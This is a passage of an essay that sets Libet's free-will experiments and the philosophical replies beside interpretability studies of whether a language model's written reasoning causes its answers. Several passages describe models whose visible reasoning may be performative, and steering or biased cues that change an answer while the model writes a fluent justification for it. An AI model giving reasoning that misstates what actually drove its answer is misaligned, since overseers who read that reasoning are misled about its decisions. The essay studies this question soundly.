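Esakkiraja and colleagues favour an interpretation close to the popular reading of Libet. They ask whether a model thinks first and then decides, or decides first and then thinks, and suggest that some visible reasoning may be performative. They point to cases where steering made the reasoning longer but didn't change the choice. On one set of questions, when steering failed to stop Qwen3-4B from calling a tool, its reasoning grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477. They infer that such reasoning may have little effect on the decision.

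But steering may have pushed the model away from the call, and the model may have needed the extra reasoning to return to its original choice. The length of the reasoning can't distinguish these explanations, though cutting the steered reasoning short at different points and forcing an answer might distinguish them.

Others regard the computation before the text as part of deciding. In the essay *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?*, Jonathan Laserson compares the J-space experiments with the neuroscientist William Newsome's work on monkeys. In 1990, Newsome's group studied neurons whose activity predicted whether a monkey would judge a cloud of dots to be moving left or right. Stimulating the neurons tuned to rightward motion made the monkey choose right more often. Changing the J-space likewise changes a model's answer, and Laserson concludes that what the model can report is "one of the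 places where the decision itself happens". Information Philosopher's *The Neuroscience of Free Will* takes a similar view of people, and suggests that the early RP might belong to a stage of developing options, before the person evaluates them and decides.

Models can take useful steps without writing them down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude represented "spider" internally and answered 8. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced that internal representation with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model used the concept to find the answer.

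Still, a model can work out an answer in two steps without weighing reasons for and against it, and some early answers may require neither. Removing the strongest J-space directions reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected its answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Boppana and colleagues found their clearest early answers on a version of those questions. They studied other models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but those models may have recalled the early answers without deliberating silently.

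To find unwritten deliberation, researchers would have to look for the considerations as well as the answer. Cox and Esakkiraja trained their probes to predict only the outcome. For the sentence about Lionel Messi's free throw, researchers could test whether a model represents Messi's sport before it writes anything, and whether changing that representation from football to basketball at that point changes its verdict.

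## What do the findings show about free choice?

Popular accounts often go straight from Libet's averages to the conclusion that nobody has free will. Philosophers are particularly divided over what his experiments imply, as Stephen Morris observes, and those who reject the sceptical conclusion disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. For a single choice, the argument runs as follows:

1. An unconscious event settles the choice.
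2. That event comes before the person's conscious intention or deliberation.
3. Once something has settled a choice, nothing that comes later can cause it.
4. A choice is free only if conscious intention or deliberation causes it.

So the choice is not free.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if all four premises are. The first two premises are empirical, and the experiments bear on them. The third can be accepted without an experiment because it follows from the meaning of "settle" and the assumption that causes don't come after their effects. The fourth is a philosophical claim about what freedom requires, and no brain recording could confirm or refute it.

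The argument works only if "settle" means the same thing throughout. If an early event only makes a choice more likely, or produces an intention that the person can still revise, later deliberation may still help cause the outcome. The early event must therefore fix the choice so that the person can no longer revise it. A conclusion about free will in general also requires that all choices resemble the ones in the laboratory.

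### Libet's way out

Libet did not draw the sceptical conclusion himself. He thought people can consciously veto an act, so he denied that its unconscious beginning determines whether it happens. However, he accepted a strong form of the fourth premise, since he held that people are responsible only for what they can consciously control.

Libet's position therefore depends entirely on the veto. If an unconscious event determines whether someone vetoes an urge, the same four premises imply that the veto isn't free either. Some critics would still count such a veto as the person's own choice. Libet replied that nobody holds people responsible for what they do during certain epileptic seizures or for the outbursts of Tourette's syndrome, and he saw no reason to treat other unconscious choices differently.

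Conscious control may be missing both in a seizure and when an unconscious process stops a student from shouting an obscenity at a professor, but the two differ in whether the person's reasons affect what happens. A seizure runs its course whatever the person believes or wants. The process that stops the student may depend on what the student knows about the likely consequences and how much the student cares about them.

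Libet also extended his findings from wrist movements to voluntary acts in general. He compared this to measuring the charge of an electron in one system and concluding that it is the same in all others. Other researchers had found readiness potentials before people began to speak or write. In his own experiments, the time at which people reported first being aware of wanting to move (W) was much the same whether or not they had planned roughly when to move.

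Choices may not all be alike, so findings about one kind may not apply to another. In the experiment with charities, brain activity before choices that mattered to people differed considerably from activity before arbitrary ones. Libet distinguished deliberating about what to do from the final intention to act now. Even if brain activity always began before the conscious intention to act now, conscious deliberation hours earlier could still have caused the act.

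### Did anything settle the choice?

The philosopher Alfred Mele denies that the RP marks an intention. He distinguishes wanting from intending, which Triggiani, Mele and colleagues illustrate with a man who wants to go to two parties held at the same time, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. Wanting to go to both doesn't settle what he will do. Once he decides on San Diego, he has an intention and starts to make travel plans.

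The readiness potential, the brain activity half a second before a wrist movement, may be more like a want than a decision. Triggiani and colleagues suggest that it may be part of a process that often, but not always, leads to an intention a few hundred milliseconds later. In that case, it would come before the conscious intention because it comes before any intention, conscious or not.

Unconscious intentions may still occur, and the same review describes an experiment that may have detected some. In 2013, Schneider and colleagues used a computer to predict from people's EEG when they were about to move. Each prediction turned on a light, and the participants then said what they had been thinking. After about 30 per cent of the predictions, they had not been thinking about moving. Tests before and after the experiment put the rate of false alarms at 15 per cent. Even if all the false alarms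 were among the 30 per cent, that would leave 15 per cent of the predictions in which, according to the review, the brain had formed an intention without the person's awareness.

The subtraction assumes that the rate of false alarms was the same during the main experiment. Calling the remaining cases intentions is also an inference, since the computer recognised only activity that usually comes before a movement. By Mele's own distinction, that activity might have been likely to produce an intention but not yet have done so. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preparation can come before awareness than that preparation settles what the person will do.

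Nahmias gives a simpler reason to doubt that brain activity settles choices several seconds ahead. His 2015 *Scientific American* essay, *Why We Have Free Will*, discusses an experiment in which people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. Brain activity predicted the choice four seconds before they were aware of making it, but only about 10 per cent better than chance. Nahmias points out that people can react to a change in their situation in much less than four seconds, as drivers must to avoid crashes.

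A choice that can change when a pedestrian steps into the road is not yet a commitment in the strict sense. The choice might still have been certain as long as nothing unexpected happened, and quick reactions don't rule that out.

### What the feeling of will can tell us

Wegner's work undermines a reply many people would make to the sceptical argument, that they can feel their decisions causing their actions. Besides the cases described earlier, Wegner cites an experiment in which people heard a click and moved whichever index finger they chose. Magnetic pulses to the motor cortex on one side of the brain strongly influenced which finger they moved when they responded quickly, but they still reported that they had willed the movements.

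In such a case, an outside influence helps select the movement without the person noticing, so the feeling of will is poor evidence that the person's own decision was the cause. But the experiment does not show that decisions never cause movements, because most movements happen without magnetic stimulation.

Wegner himself allowed that conscious thoughts may cause actions. His theory therefore removes one objection to the sceptical argument without establishing the argument's premises.

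### No single moment of decision

The second premise assumes that a conscious intention begins at a time researchers can compare with the time of a brain event. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected this assumption. To give a W report, a person must match a decision to a position of the clock. Dennett argued that this presupposes a place in the brain where signals about both arrive together for the person to compare. He called this imaginary place the Cartesian Theater, after René Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the body.

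Dennett's *The Self as a Responding—and Responsible—Artifact* describes the unified self as an illusion and the real agent as a set of competing processes that are only partly coherent. On this view, a decision is spread out over time and across the brain, so there may be no exact moment at which "the person" becomes aware of deciding.

A process without a sharp beginning can still clearly come after something else. A quarrel may have no exact first moment, but we can know that it started after dinner. If brain activity really did settle a choice seven seconds before any part of the conscious process, spreading the decision over half a second wouldn't change the order. Dennett's point most weakens conclusions that depend on a few tenths of a second, as Libet's do.

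Dennett also objected to treating the person as a mere witness to what the brain does. The neuroscientist Sam Harris had written that events in his brain made him choose coffee over tea and that he could not influence them. Dennett (2017) replies in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* that Harris can influence such events, though not at the moment they take effect. A tennis player has no time to deliberate once the serve is on its way, but earlier practice and decisions affect whether the player returns it with a lob or a hard backhand.

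Conscious deliberation can help to cause a choice without coming immediately before it. The deliberation may even take effect through an unconscious event just before the choice. This may have happened with Libet's volunteers, who had already agreed to move.

The fourth premise may also be too strong. Dennett says "thank you" out of habit, without being aware of what in his brain makes him say it. He still considers this free, because he would have overridden the habit if he had had a reason to. Triggiani and colleagues give the example of unlocking an office door in the morning. People do this intentionally, but they have no need to decide, because they aren't uncertain about whether to do it, and they probably don't notice having an intention. Perhaps people have to be conscious of what they are doing to act freely, but not of the intention itself, which is what a W report is about.

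Harris accused Dennett of changing the subject, arguing that people identify with their conscious experience, not with everything that happens in their brains. Dennett replied that this common idea of the self is wrong and that a better account of free will should correct it, just as astronomers corrected the idea that the sun goes round the earth without denying that the sun exists. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects whether we see an unconscious process as part of how a person chooses or as something that happens to the person.

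### Choices that bypass a person's reasons

According to Nahmias, brain activity threatens freedom only if it produces our choices without our deliberation having any effect, which he calls bypassing in other work. If the neural activity before a choice *is* the person's weighing of reasons, it doesn't bypass that weighing, however early it begins. The magnetic pulses do bypass it, at least in part, because they bias the choice toward one finger regardless of the person's reasons.

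Nahmias and two colleagues tested whether people share this view. Hundreds of students read about Jill, a woman in the distant future who wears a brain-imaging cap for a month. Scientists use her earlier brain activity to correctly predict everything she thinks and does, even when she tries to fool them. More than 80 per cent of the students thought such technology was possible, but 87 per cent said Jill still had free will. About three quarters denied that the technology would show that people lack free will.

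Most students kept this view as long as nobody could use the technology to control people's decisions. Nahmias suggests that they thought of the scanner as recording Jill's reasoning, not as evidence that something else was making her act. The survey counts against the claim that perfect prediction would contradict what people ordinarily mean by free will, though it can't show that Jill would really be free.

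Whether deliberation makes a difference is a separate question, and Nahmias cites evidence that it does. In one study, some dieters formed a conscious intention to ignore thoughts of tempting food whenever they came to mind. They ate less of that food than dieters who had only set a goal of losing weight. Like the study of breast examinations, this suggests that specific plans affect behaviour, but not that the plans have to be conscious.

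He also argues from evolution. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy, so he thinks evolution would be unlikely to preserve elaborate conscious thought if it had no influence on behaviour. This is weaker evidence, because the 20 per cent covers everything the brain does and we don't know how much of it goes to conscious thought.

Bypassing can be partial. Nahmias accepts that biases and features of our surroundings often influence us without our knowledge, and that we have less free will than many people believe. The shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right may be an example. If they chose that pair because of where it lay, an irrelevant fact helped determine their choice, but they may still have responded to other facts, such as which items were stockings and which pair looked damaged.

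### Prior causes don't settle the dispute

Suppose neuroscientists traced someone's choice to a complete chain of causes that began before the person was born. Compatibilists would say that whether the choice was free depends on what kind of causes they were. Dennett calls an intention that results from thoughts about the best course of action "the very epitome of freedom". Libertarians would say that the choice was not free, because earlier events had settled it. Both groups could accept the same brain recordings and still disagree. In a 2009 survey that Dennett cites, about 59 per cent of philosophers were compatibilists, 13 per cent were libertarians, and 12 per cent were hard determinists, who think that prior causes settle every choice, so people have no free will.

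Part of the disagreement is about what "could have done otherwise" means. Dennett compares this to asking whether a car going 60 miles per hour can go 80. It can, if the driver presses harder on the accelerator. Nobody tests this by repeating exactly the same conditions to see whether the speed changes. He thinks we should judge a person's ability to act differently in the same way, by how the person behaves when conditions vary. Libertarians disagree because they think what matters is whether the person could have chosen differently in exactly the same conditions.

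The experiments don't show that prior causes determine every choice. A prediction that is right 60 per cent of the time leaves this open, and even an unpredictable event may be fully determined by its causes. Libet considered both determinism and its denial unproven. He took the nearly universal feeling of free choice as evidence against determinism and concluded that undetermined free will was "at least as good, if not a better, scientific option". But people in the experiment with magnetic pulses could not feel the pulses' influence on their choice of finger. A feeling of freedom is therefore weak evidence that a choice had no determining causes.

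Some sceptics about free will don't rely on Libet's results. Derk Pereboom argues that people lack the kind of free will they would need to truly deserve blame. His best-known argument uses four versions of a case in which a man called Plum commits murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists directly manipulate Plum's reasoning. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing has the same effect. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary person in a world where prior causes determine everything.

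In every version, Plum weighs his reasons, acts on his own desires, and would have acted differently given certain other reasons. Most people would hesitate to blame him in the first version. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring versions differ enough to justify blaming him in one but not the other, so we shouldn't blame him in the fourth version either. Compatibilists have to find a relevant difference or accept that Plum is responsible even when neuroscientists manipulate him.

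This argument doesn't depend on brain recordings like Libet's, and it would be just as strong if conscious intentions always came a full minute before the RP. The same is true of Galen Strawson's argument that ultimate responsibility would require people to be the cause of themselves. Dennett agrees that nobody can be the cause of themselves, but he thinks ordinary responsibility only requires abilities that most adults have acquired, such as learning from experience and controlling their impulses.

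### Would randomness help?

In *Living without free will*, Susan Blackmore argues that every event is either caused by something earlier or truly random, and that neither leaves room for what most people would call free will. The leaky stochastic accumulator model is a good test of the second possibility because its noise sets the exact moment of each movement.

If this noise is truly random, nothing in the past settles whether someone moves after 6.8 seconds or 7.3. That would satisfy the libertarian demand that prior causes leave the outcome open. But libertarians also want the person to control which outcome occurs, and a random fluctuation doesn't provide that control. Bonicalzi and Haggard similarly ask what a conscious decision to move *now* could contribute if the signal crosses the threshold at a random time.

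Libertarians can look for freedom in choices other than when to move a wrist. Robert Kane, for example, places the crucial indeterminism in rare, difficult choices that help form a person's character. The accumulator model wasn't designed to explain such choices, so it doesn't refute his view. It doesn't support it either, because Kane would still have to explain how a person controls an undetermined choice.

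Randomness doesn't necessarily take away control either. Dennett imagines a space pirate who will destroy the world unless you answer three questions correctly. A random quantum event determines whether you answer each one with a button or a foot pedal. Nobody could predict your exact movements, but you save the world because you know the answers. Likewise, if someone has decided to pick up a cup of coffee, a random fluctuation may determine exactly when they reach for it without making the action any less their own.

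It also matters *how* an intention causes an action. Bonicalzi and Haggard describe a man hiding in a tree who wants to shoot someone. The desire makes him so nervous that he trembles, falls and shoots the victim by accident. His desire caused the shooting, but he had no control over it. So even if conscious intentions cause actions, those actions may not be free.

### The same argument applied to a language model

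For a language model, written reasoning takes the place of conscious intention or deliberation. The argument then becomes:

1. A state of the activations before the written reasoning settles the answer.
2. That state comes before the written reasoning.
3. Once something has settled an answer, nothing that comes later can cause it.
4. An answer is a product of the written reasoning only if that reasoning causes it.

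So the answer is not a product of the written reasoning.

The second premise is now true by definition and the fourth is hardly controversial, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first. But the conclusion is much weaker than in the human case, because it concerns only the written text. The model might still have processed relevant reasons before it wrote anything.

DeepSeek-R1's answer about the term "New World Order", which the probe predicted confidently from the start, is a good test case for easy questions. The probe alone can't establish that the early state settled the answer. If the early state did settle it, the answer bypassed the written reasoning but not necessarily the model's reasons, because the model may have used the meaning of the term and the wording of the four options to find it.

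Researchers could test this by changing the question. The early answer should change if they rewrite the options so that a different one is correct, and stay the same if they change only an irrelevant detail. An early answer that passed both tests would be more like Jill's predictable decisions than like a finger movement caused by a magnetic pulse.

Biased cues and steering are more like the magnetic pulse. Both can change a model's answer without being a reason for it. The model may still write a fluent argument for that answer, much as people reported having willed a movement that the pulse had influenced.

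The later reasoning might matter even when it didn't produce the early answer. Dennett considers his habitual "thank you" free because he could override the habit if he had a reason to, and written reasoning might act as a similar safeguard. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, faulty reasoning often overrode the early answers about anachronisms. But the errors came from outside the models, so the result doesn't show that the models would have corrected their own mistakes.

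The question about a line of Python code is a harder case for the same model, because the probe stopped predicting the Python 2 answer only at about the time the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. The early state can't have settled the answer, because the model gave a different one. The change also fits the fact that the question was about Python 3, as one would expect if the model was working through the problem.

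It is less clear whether writing the sentence about Python 3 caused the change. The model's activations might have changed first and led to both the sentence and the new answer. To test this, researchers could remove the sentence, prevent later tokens from using the activations computed there, and see whether the model returned to the Python 2 answer. They could also add the sentence at the start of the reasoning and see whether the new answer appeared earlier. If both happened, the sentence would be a cause of the answer and not just a report of an earlier change.

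Chance may also have played a part, and another run on the same prompt might never mention Python 3. But randomness in picking tokens doesn't give the model more control over its answer, just as a random fluctuation doesn't give a person more control over when to move.

Dennett compares a bridge player with a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card. A careless player may do the same on one occasion, but would sometimes play a lower card if the situation called for it. A model that changes its answer when the relevant facts change is more like the player in this respect, whether the change occurs before or during the written reasoning.

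This sensitivity to reasons doesn't make a model an agent with free will. A chess program also plays a different move when the position changes, and few people would hold it responsible for losing. The experiments on early answers do not address whether a language model has aims of its own or is conscious of anything.
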